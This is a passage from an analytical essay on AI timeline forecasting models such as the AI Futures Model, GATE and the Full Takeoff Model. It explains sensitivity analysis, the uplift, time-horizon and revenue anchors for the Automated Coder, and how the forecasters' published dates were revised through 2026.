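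The main disagreement about the takeoff is how fast research taste improves. Replacing only Kokotajlo's value for this parameter with the 2.1 that Lifland used at the time lengthens Kokotajlo's takeoff from 1 year to 1.75 years.

### Importance that the shares cannot measure

A parameter without a range accounts for none of the variance, however much it matters. Kwa's compute path, for example, strongly affects the date, but its share of the variance would be zero because it is the same in every run.

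A range that is too narrow causes a similar problem. Saltelli discusses a safety model for Yucca Mountain, the proposed American repository for radioactive waste. The model combined 286 smaller models and assumed that water would seep slowly through the rock. Later evidence suggested that the rock's permeability might be 10,000 times higher than assumed. A sensitivity analysis using the original range can correctly divide the spread among the parameters, but it would not measure the effect of such a revision. It is therefore worth recalculating the shares in timeline models with a much wider range for any parameter that rests on a guess.

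The shares also do not reflect errors in a model's equations. When the AI Futures Project replaced the *AI 2027* model, the median date for the superhuman coder moved about five years later, and changes to the modelling account for about three of those years. The largest of these changes, which reduced AI's modelled effect on research before the superhuman coder, accounts for about two years.

A user can estimate how much of the spread comes from a known structural choice by treating it as a parameter and picking one of the alternatives at random in each run. In the *AI 2027* model, with parameters at their median values, steady and shrinking doublings gave dates 20 months apart. If both are equally likely, this choice alone contributes a standard deviation of 10 months, more than the whole spread in the $D \times L$ example. But the method covers only alternatives that someone has already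 built into a model.

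## Checking the result against models built differently

Changing a model's parameters can produce only the futures its equations allow. In the three-parameter uplift model, for example, no choice of values produces a stall in uplift caused by a few coding tasks that resist automation. A user who thinks such a stall is likely has to change the equations or use another model.

The easiest structural test is to switch off a feature, using the checkboxes in the AI Futures Model or the add-ons in GATE. GATE also lets the user assume either that all workers whose tasks AI takes over move to the remaining tasks or that they all leave the labour force. The truth is probably in between, so running the model both ways gives a rough range. These tests show how much a feature affects the date, but not whether its equation is right. The user may also need to refit the model after switching a feature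 off. Without AI's help with research, for example, fitting the model to recent progress will attribute all of that progress to people.

Another option is to replace one component of the model and keep the rest. Both versions should match the same present-day data. Otherwise, part of the difference between their predicted dates will come from different starting points.

A fully independent model tests the most assumptions at once, but few models are independent. METR's small model, which has a median of late 2032, is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. GATE's link between computation and automation and the Full Takeoff Model's training requirement both draw on Cotra's work. Related models may agree because they share an assumption.

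### Three anchors for the Automated Coder

Since August 2026, users of the AI Futures Model have been able to replace one component by choosing time horizon, uplift or revenue as the anchor for the Automated Coder. One author had wanted several methods for robustness from the start, but the team ran out of time before the December 2025 launch.

All three anchors use the same automation module, which calculates coding uplift at each level of capability. Its three free parameters are today's uplift, how much coding tasks vary in difficulty, and the capability required for the Automated Coder.

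The anchors differ only in how they set the required capability. The time horizon and revenue anchors extend a trend, while the uplift anchor uses the current doubling time of the gain.

A simplified version of the module shows how a present-day growth rate can determine a future requirement. Let $f$ be the fraction of coding tasks that AI can do and $f'$ the amount by which it is rising each year. If $f$ follows the model's S-shaped curve, with its 105% ceiling, and effective compute grows steadily, the number of years until $f$ reaches 100% is

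$$t = \frac{f\,(1.05-f)}{1.05\,f'}\,\ln\frac{20\,(1.05-f)}{f}$$

If AI can do half of the tasks and the fraction is rising by 20 percentage points a year, full automation is four years away. At 40 points a year, it is two years away.

The formula also works in reverse, turning a predicted date into a current growth rate. If a time-horizon trend puts full automation two years away, the fraction should be rising by 40 points a year now. A user can therefore check whether the uplift growth rates implied by the time-horizon and revenue anchors match current evidence. This compares the anchors using present data instead of only comparing their predicted dates.

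### The revenue anchor

The revenue anchor assumes that the leading AI developer's annualized revenue grows exponentially with its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to the AI Futures Project, revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. At the current pace of 15 points a year, revenue would grow tenfold a year. The forecasters expect growth to slow soon, so their median estimates for the current rate are five- to sevenfold a year. Each forecaster also guesses how much revenue the leading company would have when it first achieves the Automated Coder.

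If revenue grows by a factor of $g$ a year while the ECI rises by 15 points, the remaining distance in ECI points is

$$15 \times \frac{\log_{10}(R_{\text{AC}}/R_{\text{now}})}{\log_{10} g}$$

where $R_{\text{now}}$ is today's revenue and $R_{\text{AC}}$ the revenue at the Automated Coder. The table uses an invented starting revenue of $50 billion and two invented requirements, and assumes that the ECI keeps rising by 15 points a year.

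| Revenue growth per year | ECI points per tenfold increase | Months to $1 trillion | Months to $5 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 15 | 16 | 24 |
| 7-fold | 18 | 18 | 28 |
| 5-fold | 21 | 22 | 34 |
| 3-fold | 31 | 33 | 50 |

The last row is there because the choice of company matters. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue roughly tripled in a year, from $13 billion to over $40 billion. Anthropic's grew from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in one quarter. The tenfold trend therefore resembles Anthropic's growth much more than OpenAI's, although OpenAI had the higher revenue in 2025. The paper also notes that technology companies with over $1 billion in revenue very rarely grow by more than 100% a year, which supports the forecasters' decision to assume a slowdown.

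Linking revenue to the ECI rather than to the calendar has the advantage that, if data centre construction slows, the ECI and revenue both rise more slowly in the model. However, the method leaves out other causes of revenue growth, such as companies using more of their compute to serve customers or earning a higher margin on it. Readers of the AI Futures Project's blog added that some of the 2026 revenue may come from trial projects and supplier-financed deals, which can grow without any gain in capability. Conversely, competition could keep revenue low while AI improves.

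### Weights and the combined forecast

Of the three anchors, every forecaster gives uplift the most weight. Kokotajlo gives it 49.9%, according to a reader who quoted the model's website. The forecasters find the requirement for uplift the clearest, and they expect uplift to stay closer to an exponential trend than time horizon does. But time horizon is easier to measure, and revenue at least comes from outside the coding evaluations.

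The model combines the anchors as a weighted mixture. The probability that the Automated Coder arrives by a given date is the weighted average of the three anchors' probabilities for that date:

$$P(\text{AC by } t) = w_1P_1(t) + w_2P_2(t) + w_3P_3(t)$$

In an invented example, the weights are 50%, 30% and 20%, and the anchors give probabilities of 70%, 60% and 40% for the end of 2028. The combined probability is 61%. A mixture preserves disagreement, since an anchor with very late dates adds a late tail in proportion to its weight. But if all three anchors gave the same distribution, the mixture would be just as wide as any one of them, so agreement between anchors does not narrow it.

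With Kokotajlo's values, the uplift anchor alone gives a median of October 2027 for the Automated Coder (10th percentile November 2026, 90th percentile May 2031). The three-parameter model with his median values gives May 2028, seven months later, although both forecasts start from the same evidence about uplift. One reason is that the gain doubles faster in the full model as automation approaches 100%. Another may be that the earlier date is the median of many runs, while the later one comes from a single run.

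### How much the agreement is worth

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues were surprised that the three anchors gave quite similar dates, and saw this as a somewhat encouraging sign that the forecast was robust. Kokotajlo made his own forecast slightly more confident than the mixture because the dates were so similar.

His final forecast for the Automated Coder has a 10th percentile of January 2027, a median of November 2027 and a 90th percentile of April 2030. The range from the 10th to the 90th percentile is 39 months, which is 28% narrower than the 54 months for the uplift anchor alone.

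Whether that much narrowing is reasonable depends on how independent the anchors are. Suppose the three anchors give equally uncertain estimates of the date, and a fraction $\rho$ of each estimate's variance comes from errors shared by all three. Averaging reduces the other errors but not the shared ones, so the average is as precise as one of $3/(1+2\rho)$ independent estimates.

| Share of variance from common errors | Equivalent independent estimates | Reduction in standard deviation |
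|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 42% |
| 25% | 2 | 29% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 18% |
| 80% | 1.15 | 7% |

If the other two anchors have ranges about as wide as uplift's, Kokotajlo's narrowing would be appropriate if only about a quarter of the variance came from common errors. That seems too low, because the anchors have a lot in common:

- **Input series.** All three use the same projections of staff and compute. If chips run short in 2028, all three dates are too early.
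- **Research feedback.** The same equations determine how much AI speeds up research and how quickly improvements get harder to find.
- **The automation module.** Today's uplift and the spread of task difficulty enter every version, even when time horizon or revenue sets the requirement.
- **The forecasters.** The same person chooses all the values for a given forecast, with the same general expectations about AI.

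The models differ in the trend they measure and in what they require for the Automated Coder. METR's tasks, reports of uplift and company revenue have different weaknesses. For example, supplier financing can distort revenue, but it doesn't affect a staff survey, and revenue doesn't depend on whether METR's tasks are representative. If the models agree on a date, an error in one of these measurements is therefore less likely to have produced it.

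The choice of forecaster may matter more than the choice of anchor. The final median for the Automated Coder is November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. The first and last dates are 26 months apart, which is hard to call similar, although adjustments made outside the model account for part of the gap. When a reader pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts had not converged, one of the authors called this somewhat concerning.

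The agreement also depends on when the comparison takes place. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of new time-horizon data and revised estimates. With the December 2025 inputs, the time-horizon anchor would probably have given a noticeably later date than uplift did in August. Because superexponential growth is disputed, a modeler could choose assumptions that make the time-horizon date agree with almost any other. Kokotajlo is unlikely to have matched the dates deliberately, since he did not calculate them while choosing values, but he already had a published forecast in mind.

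New evidence soon revealed an error in one of the shared assumptions. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues called METR's estimate of how much AI was accelerating progress at Anthropic "very unexpected". They then revised their forecasts for a later milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, which is reached when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human team without AI. All of them now expected it would probably arrive in 2027, whereas previously even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of it before 2029. Comparing the three anchors could not have exposed this error, because they all used the same research feedback.

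The three anchors probably provide support closer to that of one and a half independent estimates than three. A user can partly check this by holding each anchor's own parameters at their medians and varying only the shared ones. The share of the variance that remains is a lower limit on $\rho$, because the test cannot measure bias from one person choosing all the values.

A more independent check would measure whether companies can manage without programmers. One commenter suggested recording how much coding experience people have at small companies that successfully ship software. The commenter was replying to someone who argued that AI will take over coding gradually, so uplift shows how close AI is to doing all of it. That argument would look weaker if companies without programmers remained rare while uplift kept rising.

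### Adding the economy

GATE and the Full Takeoff Model can be used to test an assumption that all three anchors share, which is that compute growth doesn't depend on automation. In the AI Futures Model, compute follows the path the user entered, but in GATE and the Full Takeoff Model, the extra output from automation helps pay for more compute.

Leaving out this economic feedback should make little difference to runs in which the Automated Coder arrives within a year or two, since companies could not build many more data centres by then. It matters more for runs in which the Automated Coder arrives in the 2040s, because AI has time to raise output and attract investment. The AI Futures Model's latest dates may therefore be too late. The omission also affects the period after the Automated Coder arrives. Halstead thinks takeoffs of five years or more would be quite unlikely if the model included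 faster production of compute.

To test whether economic feedback matters to a forecast, a user can take a compute path from GATE and enter it into the AI Futures Model. GATE covers the whole economy, so the user has to estimate the leading company's share of the compute. Turning on investor uncertainty in GATE gives a second, probably slower path. If neither path changes the forecast date much, economic feedback is not an important source of error for that forecast.

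Neither economic model is complete. GATE has no productivity growth from research outside AI, and its list of tasks never changes, so automation cannot create new jobs for people. In the Full Takeoff Model, investment accelerates at what Davidson calls the "wake-up", when AI can automate 6% of cognitive tasks. The timing of the wake-up depends on an assumption that most users would not notice.

### How the Full Takeoff Model distributes task difficulty

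Users of the Full Takeoff Model choose the computation needed to automate all cognitive tasks, $R$, and the FLOP gap, $G$, between that requirement and the one for 20% of tasks. The code then calculates the other requirements, which are $R/G^{4/7}$ operations for half of the tasks, $R/G^{17/14}$ for 10% and $R/G^{19/14}$ for 5%.

A critic who examined the code found that, oddly, raising this formula's requirement for the hardest tasks can lower its requirement for the easiest ones. Suppose a user sets the computation needed to automate everything at 1,000 times Davidson's best guess but leaves the requirement for 20% unchanged. Both $R$ and $G$ then rise 1,000-fold. The requirement for 5% equals the one for 20% divided by $G^{5/14}$, so it falls to about a twelfth of its previous value.

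| Share of tasks automated | Davidson's best guess | Hardest tasks made harder | Same change, critic's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $10^{36}$ | $10^{39}$ | $10^{39}$ |
| 50% | $10^{33.7}$ | $10^{35}$ | $10^{36.7}$ |
| 20% | $10^{32}$ | $10^{32}$ | $10^{32}$ |
| 10% | $10^{31.1}$ | $10^{30.5}$ | $10^{31.1}$ |
| 5% | $10^{30.6}$ | $10^{29.5}$ | $10^{30.6}$ |

In the original model, this change brings the wake-up forward by about two and a half years, so a user who has become more pessimistic about the hardest tasks gets an earlier investment boom. The critic's formula makes the requirements below 20% fixed fractions of the 20% requirement, so the wake-up doesn't move. The takeoff also lasts 11 years with this formula instead of 8.6. Not all of that difference comes from the easy tasks, because the formula also makes the 50% requirement about 50 times higher.

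A second example isolates the effect better. The user thinks that an AI able to automate 20% of tasks would need only a simple improvement in method to automate the rest, so $G$ is close to 1 and $R$ is about $10^{32}$. The two formulas then give practically the same requirements from 20% upwards. In Davidson's version, even the easiest tasks need $10^{32}$ operations, which delays the wake-up by three years, and full automation arrives only a little over a year earlier than in the best-guess run. With the critic's formula, the wake-up date doesn't change and full automation arrives 3.4 years earlier than in the best-guess run. The assumption about easy tasks therefore changes the date of full automation by more than two years.

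Davidson replied that if tasks above the 20% level are close together in difficulty, the easier ones probably are too. The critic accepted this as a drawback of the alternative formula, but pointed out that the gap is a separate parameter because tasks may be closer together at some levels than at others. Davidson's formula is better if the user is changing the gap because of evidence that AI generalizes well across all kinds of tasks, and the critic's is better if the evidence is about only the hardest tasks.

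But the original formula does not match Davidson's expectations very well. He thinks the gap between 1% and 20% automation is at least about as large as the gap between 20% and 100%, or 10,000-fold at his best guess. In the code, the entire gap from the first task to 20% is only $\sqrt{G}$, or 100-fold. When the critic adjusted the easy tasks to fit Davidson's stated view, full automation came a little over two years earlier.

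The critic also disputes Davidson's general conclusion from the model that, for a given difficulty of AGI, a slower takeoff means an earlier arrival. This is true in the model if the user changes only the gap. But whatever makes the takeoff slow might also make it harder for AI to replace people in research, or prevent a trained AI from making up for less training by thinking longer. When the critic changed those settings along with the gap, the takeoff was slower and AGI arrived later.

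New tasks are harder to add. Davidson suggests that users who expect AI to create jobs it cannot do should include those jobs in the training requirement and make automated tasks count for less. The critic objects that the requirement would then depend on when AGI arrives, because a later date leaves more time for new jobs to appear. The user would have to know the date before setting the requirement used to estimate it. A model with an equation for how new tasks are created could calculate the date and the requirement together, but neither the Full Takeoff Model nor GATE has such an equation.

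## Revising the forecast when evidence arrives

A forecast can move by years without any news about AI. The forecaster may have found a mistake in the code, changed their mind about a parameter, or started forecasting a different milestone. A reader who sees only the old and new dates can easily mistake any of these for a change in the pace of AI progress.

### Separating the causes

A forecast date can change because of new data, a different judgment about a parameter, a revised equation or corrected error, or a new definition or condition. An analyst can measure each effect by starting from the old forecast, making the changes in that order, and running the model after each one. The effect of each change is the difference between the result of its run and the previous result.

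Suppose a user entered Kokotajlo's values into the three-parameter uplift model in August 2026 and returns to the forecast in February 2027, after a new study has found an uplift of 2.8. The user responds by lengthening the doubling time from 5 to 6 months. The user also adds three months for training an AI model with the latest algorithms and switches to a milestone that requires an uplift of 32 instead of 20.

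| Run | Months after August 2026 | Date | Effect | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old forecast | 5 × log₂(19 / 1) | May 2028 | | |
| Uplift of 2.8 in February | 6 + 5 × log₂(19 / 1.8) | July 2028 | 2 months | New data |
| Doubling time of 6 months | 6 + 6 × log₂(19 / 1.8) | October 2028 | 3 months | Judgment |
| Three months for training | 6 + 6 × log₂(19 / 1.8) + 3 | January 2029 | 3 months | Structure |
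| Required uplift of 32 | 6 + 6 × log₂(31 / 1.8) + 3 | May 2029 | 4 months | Definition |

The forecast moves a year later, but the measurement directly accounts for only two months of that shift. The user also lengthened the doubling time because of the study, so the effects of data and judgment can't be cleanly separated. If the August figure was right, the gain took about seven months to double, and the user chose a doubling time between seven months and the old value.

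New data should move the date only if they differ from what the user already expected. With a five-month doubling time, uplift should have reached 3.3 by February, so a study that found 3.3 would have left the date at May 2028. For the same reason, OpenAI's Astra model did not affect the August 2026 forecasts. One author told a reader of Lifland and colleagues' update that they expect a more powerful AI model every few months and try to allow for this in their forecasting model.

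The same data can also move two forecasters by different amounts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that someone may expect human-level AI to come late but benchmark scores to rise quickly, because they think benchmarks measure progress towards it poorly. It describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and the AI company Mechanize. High scores give a forecaster with this view little reason to change the date.

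### When time passes and nothing happens

A fifth cause needs no news at all. Each month that passes without the milestone rules out one possible arrival date, and the remaining dates become more likely. If $F(t)$ is the probability that the milestone arrives by date $t$, and it has not arrived by date $s$, the new probability is

$$P(T \le t \mid T > s) = \frac{F(t)-F(s)}{1-F(s)}$$

In December 2025, Kokotajlo gave a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026. Suppose this means the arrival of AGI, and AGI has not arrived by then. The remaining probabilities add up to 91%, so the user divides each by 0.91 to make them total 100%. A later year that had a 10% chance now has 11%, and his 6% chance of no AGI by 2050 becomes 6.6%.

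The median also moves, to the date by which the old forecast gave a 54.5% chance of AGI, which is the 9% now ruled out plus half of the remaining 91%. If the old forecast put about 10% on each year around the median, the new median is about five months later than the old one. It is still about seven months closer than the old median was a year ago.

Someone who thinks AGI has a 9% chance of arriving in any given year, however long it has already taken, will always have a median a little over seven years away. A forecast can therefore be consistent even if its median stays a fixed number of years in the future, as people often joke about some technologies.

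To update a simulated forecast, the user discards the runs in which the milestone would already have arrived. If the Automated Coder has not arrived by June 2027, discarding the earliest 10% of runs in the simulated uplift example moves the median only about a month later. Discarding runs also changes the average parameters, since early runs tend to have short doubling times. In the example with bell curves, discarding the earliest tenth raises the average doubling time from 5 months to 5.2, so the milestone's absence is weak evidence of a slower trend.

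A small change in a published forecast may reflect only the passage of time. A reader of the AI Futures Project's August update asked why Kokotajlo's probability of TED-AI by the end of 2027 had fallen from 25% to 23% despite strong new AI models. Another reader called the change meaningless. If the earlier forecast gave a 2.6% chance of TED-AI arriving in the months between the two forecasts, the passage of time alone would lower the probability to 23% (25 − 2.6 = 22.4, divided by 100 − 2.6 = 97.4).

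A user who refits the model to present-day data should not also divide by 0.91. The new runs start today, so none of them arrives in the past, and the extra division would count the same months twice.

### Seven months of errors and new equations

The AI Futures Project's history since *AI 2027* includes all of these causes. The table separates model dates from the forecasters' own medians.

| Revision | What moved | From and to | Size | Main causes |
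|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Model median for the superhuman coder, Lifland's values | August 2027 to November 2029 | 27 months later | Corrected errors |
| December 2025 | Model date for the superhuman coder, Lifland's median values | January 2027 to December 2031 | 5 years later | Mostly structure |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's own median for the Automated Coder | Late 2029 to mid-2028 | About 1½ years earlier | New data and judgment |
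| April 2026 | Lifland's own median for the Automated Coder | Early 2032 to mid-2030 | About 1½ years earlier | New data and judgment |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo's own median for the Automated Coder | Mid-2028 to November 2027 | About 7 months earlier | All four |
| August 2026 | Lifland's own median for the Automated Coder | Mid-2030 to January 2030 | About 6 months earlier | All four |
| November 2026 | The forecasters' own dates for the superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo's from an even chance before 2029 to probably 2027 | About a year or more earlier | New data |

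The first two rows overlap because the December comparison starts from the model as published in April 2025, which contained an error that the group corrected in the summer. Adding the two shifts would count that error twice.

The AI Futures Project also published approximate sizes for the parts of the December shift. Here they are sorted by cause.

| Change | Effect | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizons had grown more slowly than the old values predicted | 0.6 years | New data |
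| Other parameter estimates | 0.4 years | Judgment |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | 1 year | Judgment |
| Experiments now require compute | 1 year | Structure |
| AI speeds up research less before the superhuman coder arrives | 2 years | Structure and a corrected error |

New data moved the forecast by little more than half a year, far less than the changed equations did. The largest change came from correcting the old model, which neglected diminishing returns and assumed too much help from AI before the superhuman coder. The coding error that titotal found accounts for half of that excess help, and the group's choice of how to interpolate between the two points accounts for the rest.

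Even the small part attributed to data depended on the group's decision to count only 80% time horizons. The group acknowledged that this left out Claude Opus 4.5's good result at 50%.

The total shift also depends on which version of the old model the comparison uses. It is five years against the version with superexponential growth, which the group considers the closer match to its new model, and 3.25 years against the version with steady doublings. The new model still gave a 9% chance of a superhuman coder before the old model's median.

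### Model dates and personal dates

In January 2026, several newspapers reported that the forecasters had moved their prediction to a later date. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) says that some of these reports compared different statistics. They compared the most likely year in the old forecast, 2027, with the date the new model gave when all parameters were set to their medians. The articles also attributed the new date to Kokotajlo, although it was based on Lifland's parameter values.

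The scenario's dates add to the confusion. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median for AGI when the group began writing in January 2024. That median was 2027 at the time and 2028 when the group published the scenario in April 2025.

Personal medians moved less than the model's. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved about two and a half years later and Lifland's about three and a half. The model's five-year shift was for the superhuman coder, a different milestone, so the comparison is rough. One reason for the smaller shift is that Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was already later than the old model's.

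A forecaster's median can also be later than the model's for one milestone and earlier for another. In January 2026, Lifland put the Automated Coder about a year and a half later than his model did, and TED-AI about a year and a half earlier. Calling him more cautious than his model would have been accurate only for the Automated Coder.

Older personal forecasts are also hard to compare because their definitions change. The Project's record of Kokotajlo's AGI medians falls from 2050 in early 2020 to 2030 that November. But the group inferred the first date from a 40% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040, and the second was the date by which he gave a 50% chance of a "point of no return". Some of the 20-year drop may come only from this change in the event being forecast.

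### The revisions of 2026

In April 2026, the AI Futures Project gave several reasons for its earlier dates:

- It switched to version 1.1 of METR's time-horizon measurements, which showed a faster trend.
- It added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, which continued the fast trend that began in 2024.
- Partly for these reasons and partly after reanalysing older data, Kokotajlo cut his median for the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.
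- Kokotajlo lowered the 80% horizon required for the Automated Coder from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

Coding agents were also selling well. Anthropic's Claude Code had reached $2.5 billion in annualized revenue nine months after its release. Researchers at AI companies still expected automated research sooner than the group did. The group gave their opinions a little weight, reasoning that if nobody at these companies expected the Automated Coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it would arrive by then.

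The update doesn't quantify the effect of each change separately, but the formula for shrinking doublings gives a rough estimate. Suppose the 80% horizon starts at one hour and each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Kokotajlo's old values then give 40 months. Changing only the doubling time gives 29 months, changing only the requirement gives 38, and changing both gives 27. Most of the shift therefore comes from the shorter doubling time.

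Opus 4.6 affected both parameters, which risks counting the same evidence twice. Its measured horizon is evidence about the trend. The model is also evidence about the requirement if it proved more useful in real work than its horizon suggested. But if it impressed Kokotajlo mainly because of its long horizon, the shorter doubling time already accounted for that.

Readers can sometimes check how much of a revision comes from new data. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's April update, another forecaster gave a median of early 2031 for the full automation of AI research, two years earlier than their previous median. A reader calculated that the latest trend would reach an 80% horizon of one month only about six months sooner than the forecaster's previous post had implied. The forecaster replied that they now also expected more help from AI and an earlier start to superexponential growth.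 About a year and a half of the change therefore came from judgments that the simple trend did not include.

The same forecaster first described their views as between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then decided after more thought that they were close to Lifland's, and said their views were not very stable. A forecast can change this way within days, so a user should not read much into a forecast date that moves by a few months without a stated reason.

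By August, the group had made so many changes that readers can infer little about the causes from its summary that timelines had become slightly shorter. Correcting the treatment of AI's present contribution moved dates later. The new uplift and revenue anchors replaced much of the time-horizon forecast. Kokotajlo shortened his timeline by one month because of how *AI 2027*'s predictions were doing. Nobody can say how much difference it made to assume no deliberate slowdown, because the earlier forecasts were unclear on that point. The AI Futures Project described its evidence and modelling as noticeably better, which is a real change even if the date hardly moves.

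Dates for different milestones can also move in opposite directions. According to the reader who asked about the 25%, Kokotajlo's most likely year for TED-AI moved from 2027 to 2028 in August, while his median for the Automated Coder moved earlier. One possible reason is that the August version added the time needed to train new AI models, which slows progress after coding is automated. The same reader noticed that the median for the superhuman AI researcher, December 2028, was a month later than the median for TED-AI, although an AI that matches top experts at nearly everything should already be able to do AI research. Anyone who adjusts each milestone separately should check that the dates still make sense together.

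METR's study of Anthropic was a clearer cause of the November 2026 revision. The forecasters moved a date earlier mainly because they had assumed too little acceleration from AI. In December 2025, largely because they had assumed too much, they had moved dates later by five years.

### Re-running the Full Takeoff Model

Other people can also revise a published model. In 2025, another forecaster re-ran Davidson's Full Takeoff Model with the same equations and newer inputs, making two changes. The first raised the annual growth of effective compute from about 2.5-fold to 12-fold. Epoch AI's data showed that each year training compute was growing four- to fivefold and algorithms were becoming about three times as efficient.

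The forecaster had to adjust several settings to change the growth rate. The share of computing hardware used for AI training grew by 150% a year instead of 55%. Capital, labour and compute for hardware research each grew by 14% a year more than the economy instead of 1%. The forecaster left the returns to software research at 1.25 and raised the growth of its inputs to 2.4-fold a year, so that software improved about threefold a year ($2.4^{1.25} \approx 3$). Higher returns with slower-growing inputs could have matched the same data, but would have made later research by AI more productive.

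The second change lowered the training requirement for full automation from $10^{36}$ to $2 \times 10^{32}$ operations. The forecaster estimated that the AI of late 2024 was trained with about $10^{27}$ operations of effective compute and could do 2.5% of AI research tasks. The model's curve for task difficulty then gives the compute needed for all tasks.

| Inputs | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Original | 2040 |
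| Faster growth of effective compute | Late 2034 |
| Lower training requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Faster growth alone shortens the forecast by about five years and a lower requirement alone by about eight, which together exceed the combined effect of about 11. With a lower requirement, the model spends fewer years growing, so a faster growth rate saves less time. The forecaster attributed about half of the shift to faster growth, which is right if the growth change is applied first. If it is applied second, it accounts for only about three years. Averaged over the two orders, faster growth accounts for four years and the lower requirement for seven.

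The larger part of the revision is based on the weaker evidence. The forecaster acknowledged that the 2.5% was hard to justify and considered anything from 1% to 10% plausible, while growth in training compute is much easier to measure.

The usually quoted move from 2040 to 2030 also compares different statistics. The 2030 figure is a mean, apparently of three scenarios dated 2026, 2027–28 and 2035. The scenarios include a slowdown in compute growth, and the forecaster calculated them in spreadsheets without most of the model's feedback loops. The late 2028 date is the closest match to the original 2040 run.

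Cotra revised her own Bio Anchors forecast in 2022, moving her median for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. Lifland's AGI median fell from 2050 in July 2022 to 2038 in January 2024, and he suspects that Cotra's revision was part of the reason. If so, the two revisions are not independent evidence of faster progress.

### Deciding in advance what would change the forecast

A forecaster who decides what evidence means only after seeing it can explain away almost any result. Kokotajlo's December 2025 forecast listed what he would be watching in the following year.

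| Evidence | Stated response | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark trends continue or accelerate | Earlier dates | The time-horizon trend stayed fast, and he moved his median earlier in April |
| A reliable trend in coding uplift | Re-estimate the parameters, and perhaps rebuild the model around uplift | Uplift became the main anchor in August |
| AI revenue grows fourfold or more in 2026, or only twofold or less | Earlier dates for the first, later for the second | The answer depends on the company |
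| How AI performance improves with time spent on a task, compared with people's | Could be a big change in either direction | Not among the reasons given in April or August |

The list is useful because he had expected benchmark progress to slow within a year or two, and when results came fast instead, he responded as he had said he would. The revenue test is less precise, because Anthropic's revenue has grown much faster than OpenAI's. A better test would name the company and say what a threefold rise means. When a reader asked for a revenue forecast, the group said straight trend lines gave $100 billion a year for Anthropic and $60 billion for OpenAI by the end of 2026, but it doubted Anthropic could get so far ahead with less compute.

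It also helps to write down how far the forecast would move. As an invented example, suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that the fast trend will last and 60% that it will slow down. The next three AI models have an 80% chance of staying on the trend if it lasts, and a 30% chance if it is about to slow, because a slowdown may take time to show. If all three stay on the trend, the chance that it will last becomes

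$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.8}{0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.3} = 64\%$$

If they don't, it falls to 16%. Both results are equally likely beforehand, and the average of 64% and 16% is the original 40%. If a forecaster's probabilities are consistent, the average of the possible new forecasts, weighted by how likely each one is, always equals the current forecast. A forecaster can think an increase more likely than a decrease, but only if the decrease would be larger.

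Kokotajlo wrote in December that he had private information pointing to somewhat earlier dates and that he expected his next revision to go in that direction, but he left his median unchanged. He should have made part of the change at once, unless he thought there was a small chance of a large revision toward later dates.

A long run of revisions in one direction is a sign of the same problem. From 2021 to April 2025, Lifland's median for AGI went from 2060 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and 2031. From January 2025 to January 2026, Kokotajlo's moved later four times in a row. The passage of time explains a little of Kokotajlo's drift, but it would have moved Lifland's median later, not earlier. Medians need not follow the averaging rule exactly, and several surprises in a row can point the same way by chance. Still, both forecasters may have moved too little each time.

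Forecasters who disagree could also name an observation that would favor one forecast over the other. A reader asked which milestones would settle the disagreement between Kokotajlo and Lifland, but the authors did not name any in their replies. Their April forecasts suggest a possible test, since Kokotajlo required an 80% horizon of one year and Lifland required 125 years. If AI reaches a horizon of ten years and companies still need their programmers, Kokotajlo's requirement was too low.

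### Keeping the old model

A forecaster can make these comparisons only if they have kept the old version. On 8 January 2026, the AI Futures Project corrected a problem in its December results, which moved its forecast for the superhuman coder slightly later. Later that month, it changed the website's default settings from Lifland's to Kokotajlo's. A visitor comparing the displayed dates before and after could have mistaken this change of forecaster for a revised forecast. In a reply to comments on *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, one author said the group was also switching from the superhuman coder to the somewhat weaker Automated Coder. A saved forecast therefore needs to include the milestone, the forecaster's name, the settings and the version.

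A record of reasons is just as valuable, because a forecaster's beliefs can change while the median barely moves. One commenter on the same post was more interested in which beliefs had changed than in how the dates had moved. The commenter's own median for AGI had stayed around 2032 or 2033 through 2025, perhaps a year earlier than before. But the commenter had come to think some kinds of very early AGI were more likely and others less likely, and also expected more compute by 2035.

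When a model's equations change, the clearest way to report the revision is to run the old model on the new data and show its results beside the new model's. The next table does this for December 2025, using Lifland's values for the superhuman coder. The Project published the first and last dates. The other two are estimates that assume the parts of the five-year shift can be added together.

| | Values from April 2025 | Values from December 2025 |
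|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* model | January 2027 | About January 2029 |
| AI Futures Model | About December 2029 | December 2031 |

A reader who still prefers the old equations should therefore have moved their forecast about two years later, and one who accepts the new equations but not the new values should have moved it about three years later. The Full Takeoff Model's re-run shows that effects are not always additive, so actual runs would give better dates for the two estimated cells.

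## Scoring a model against what happened

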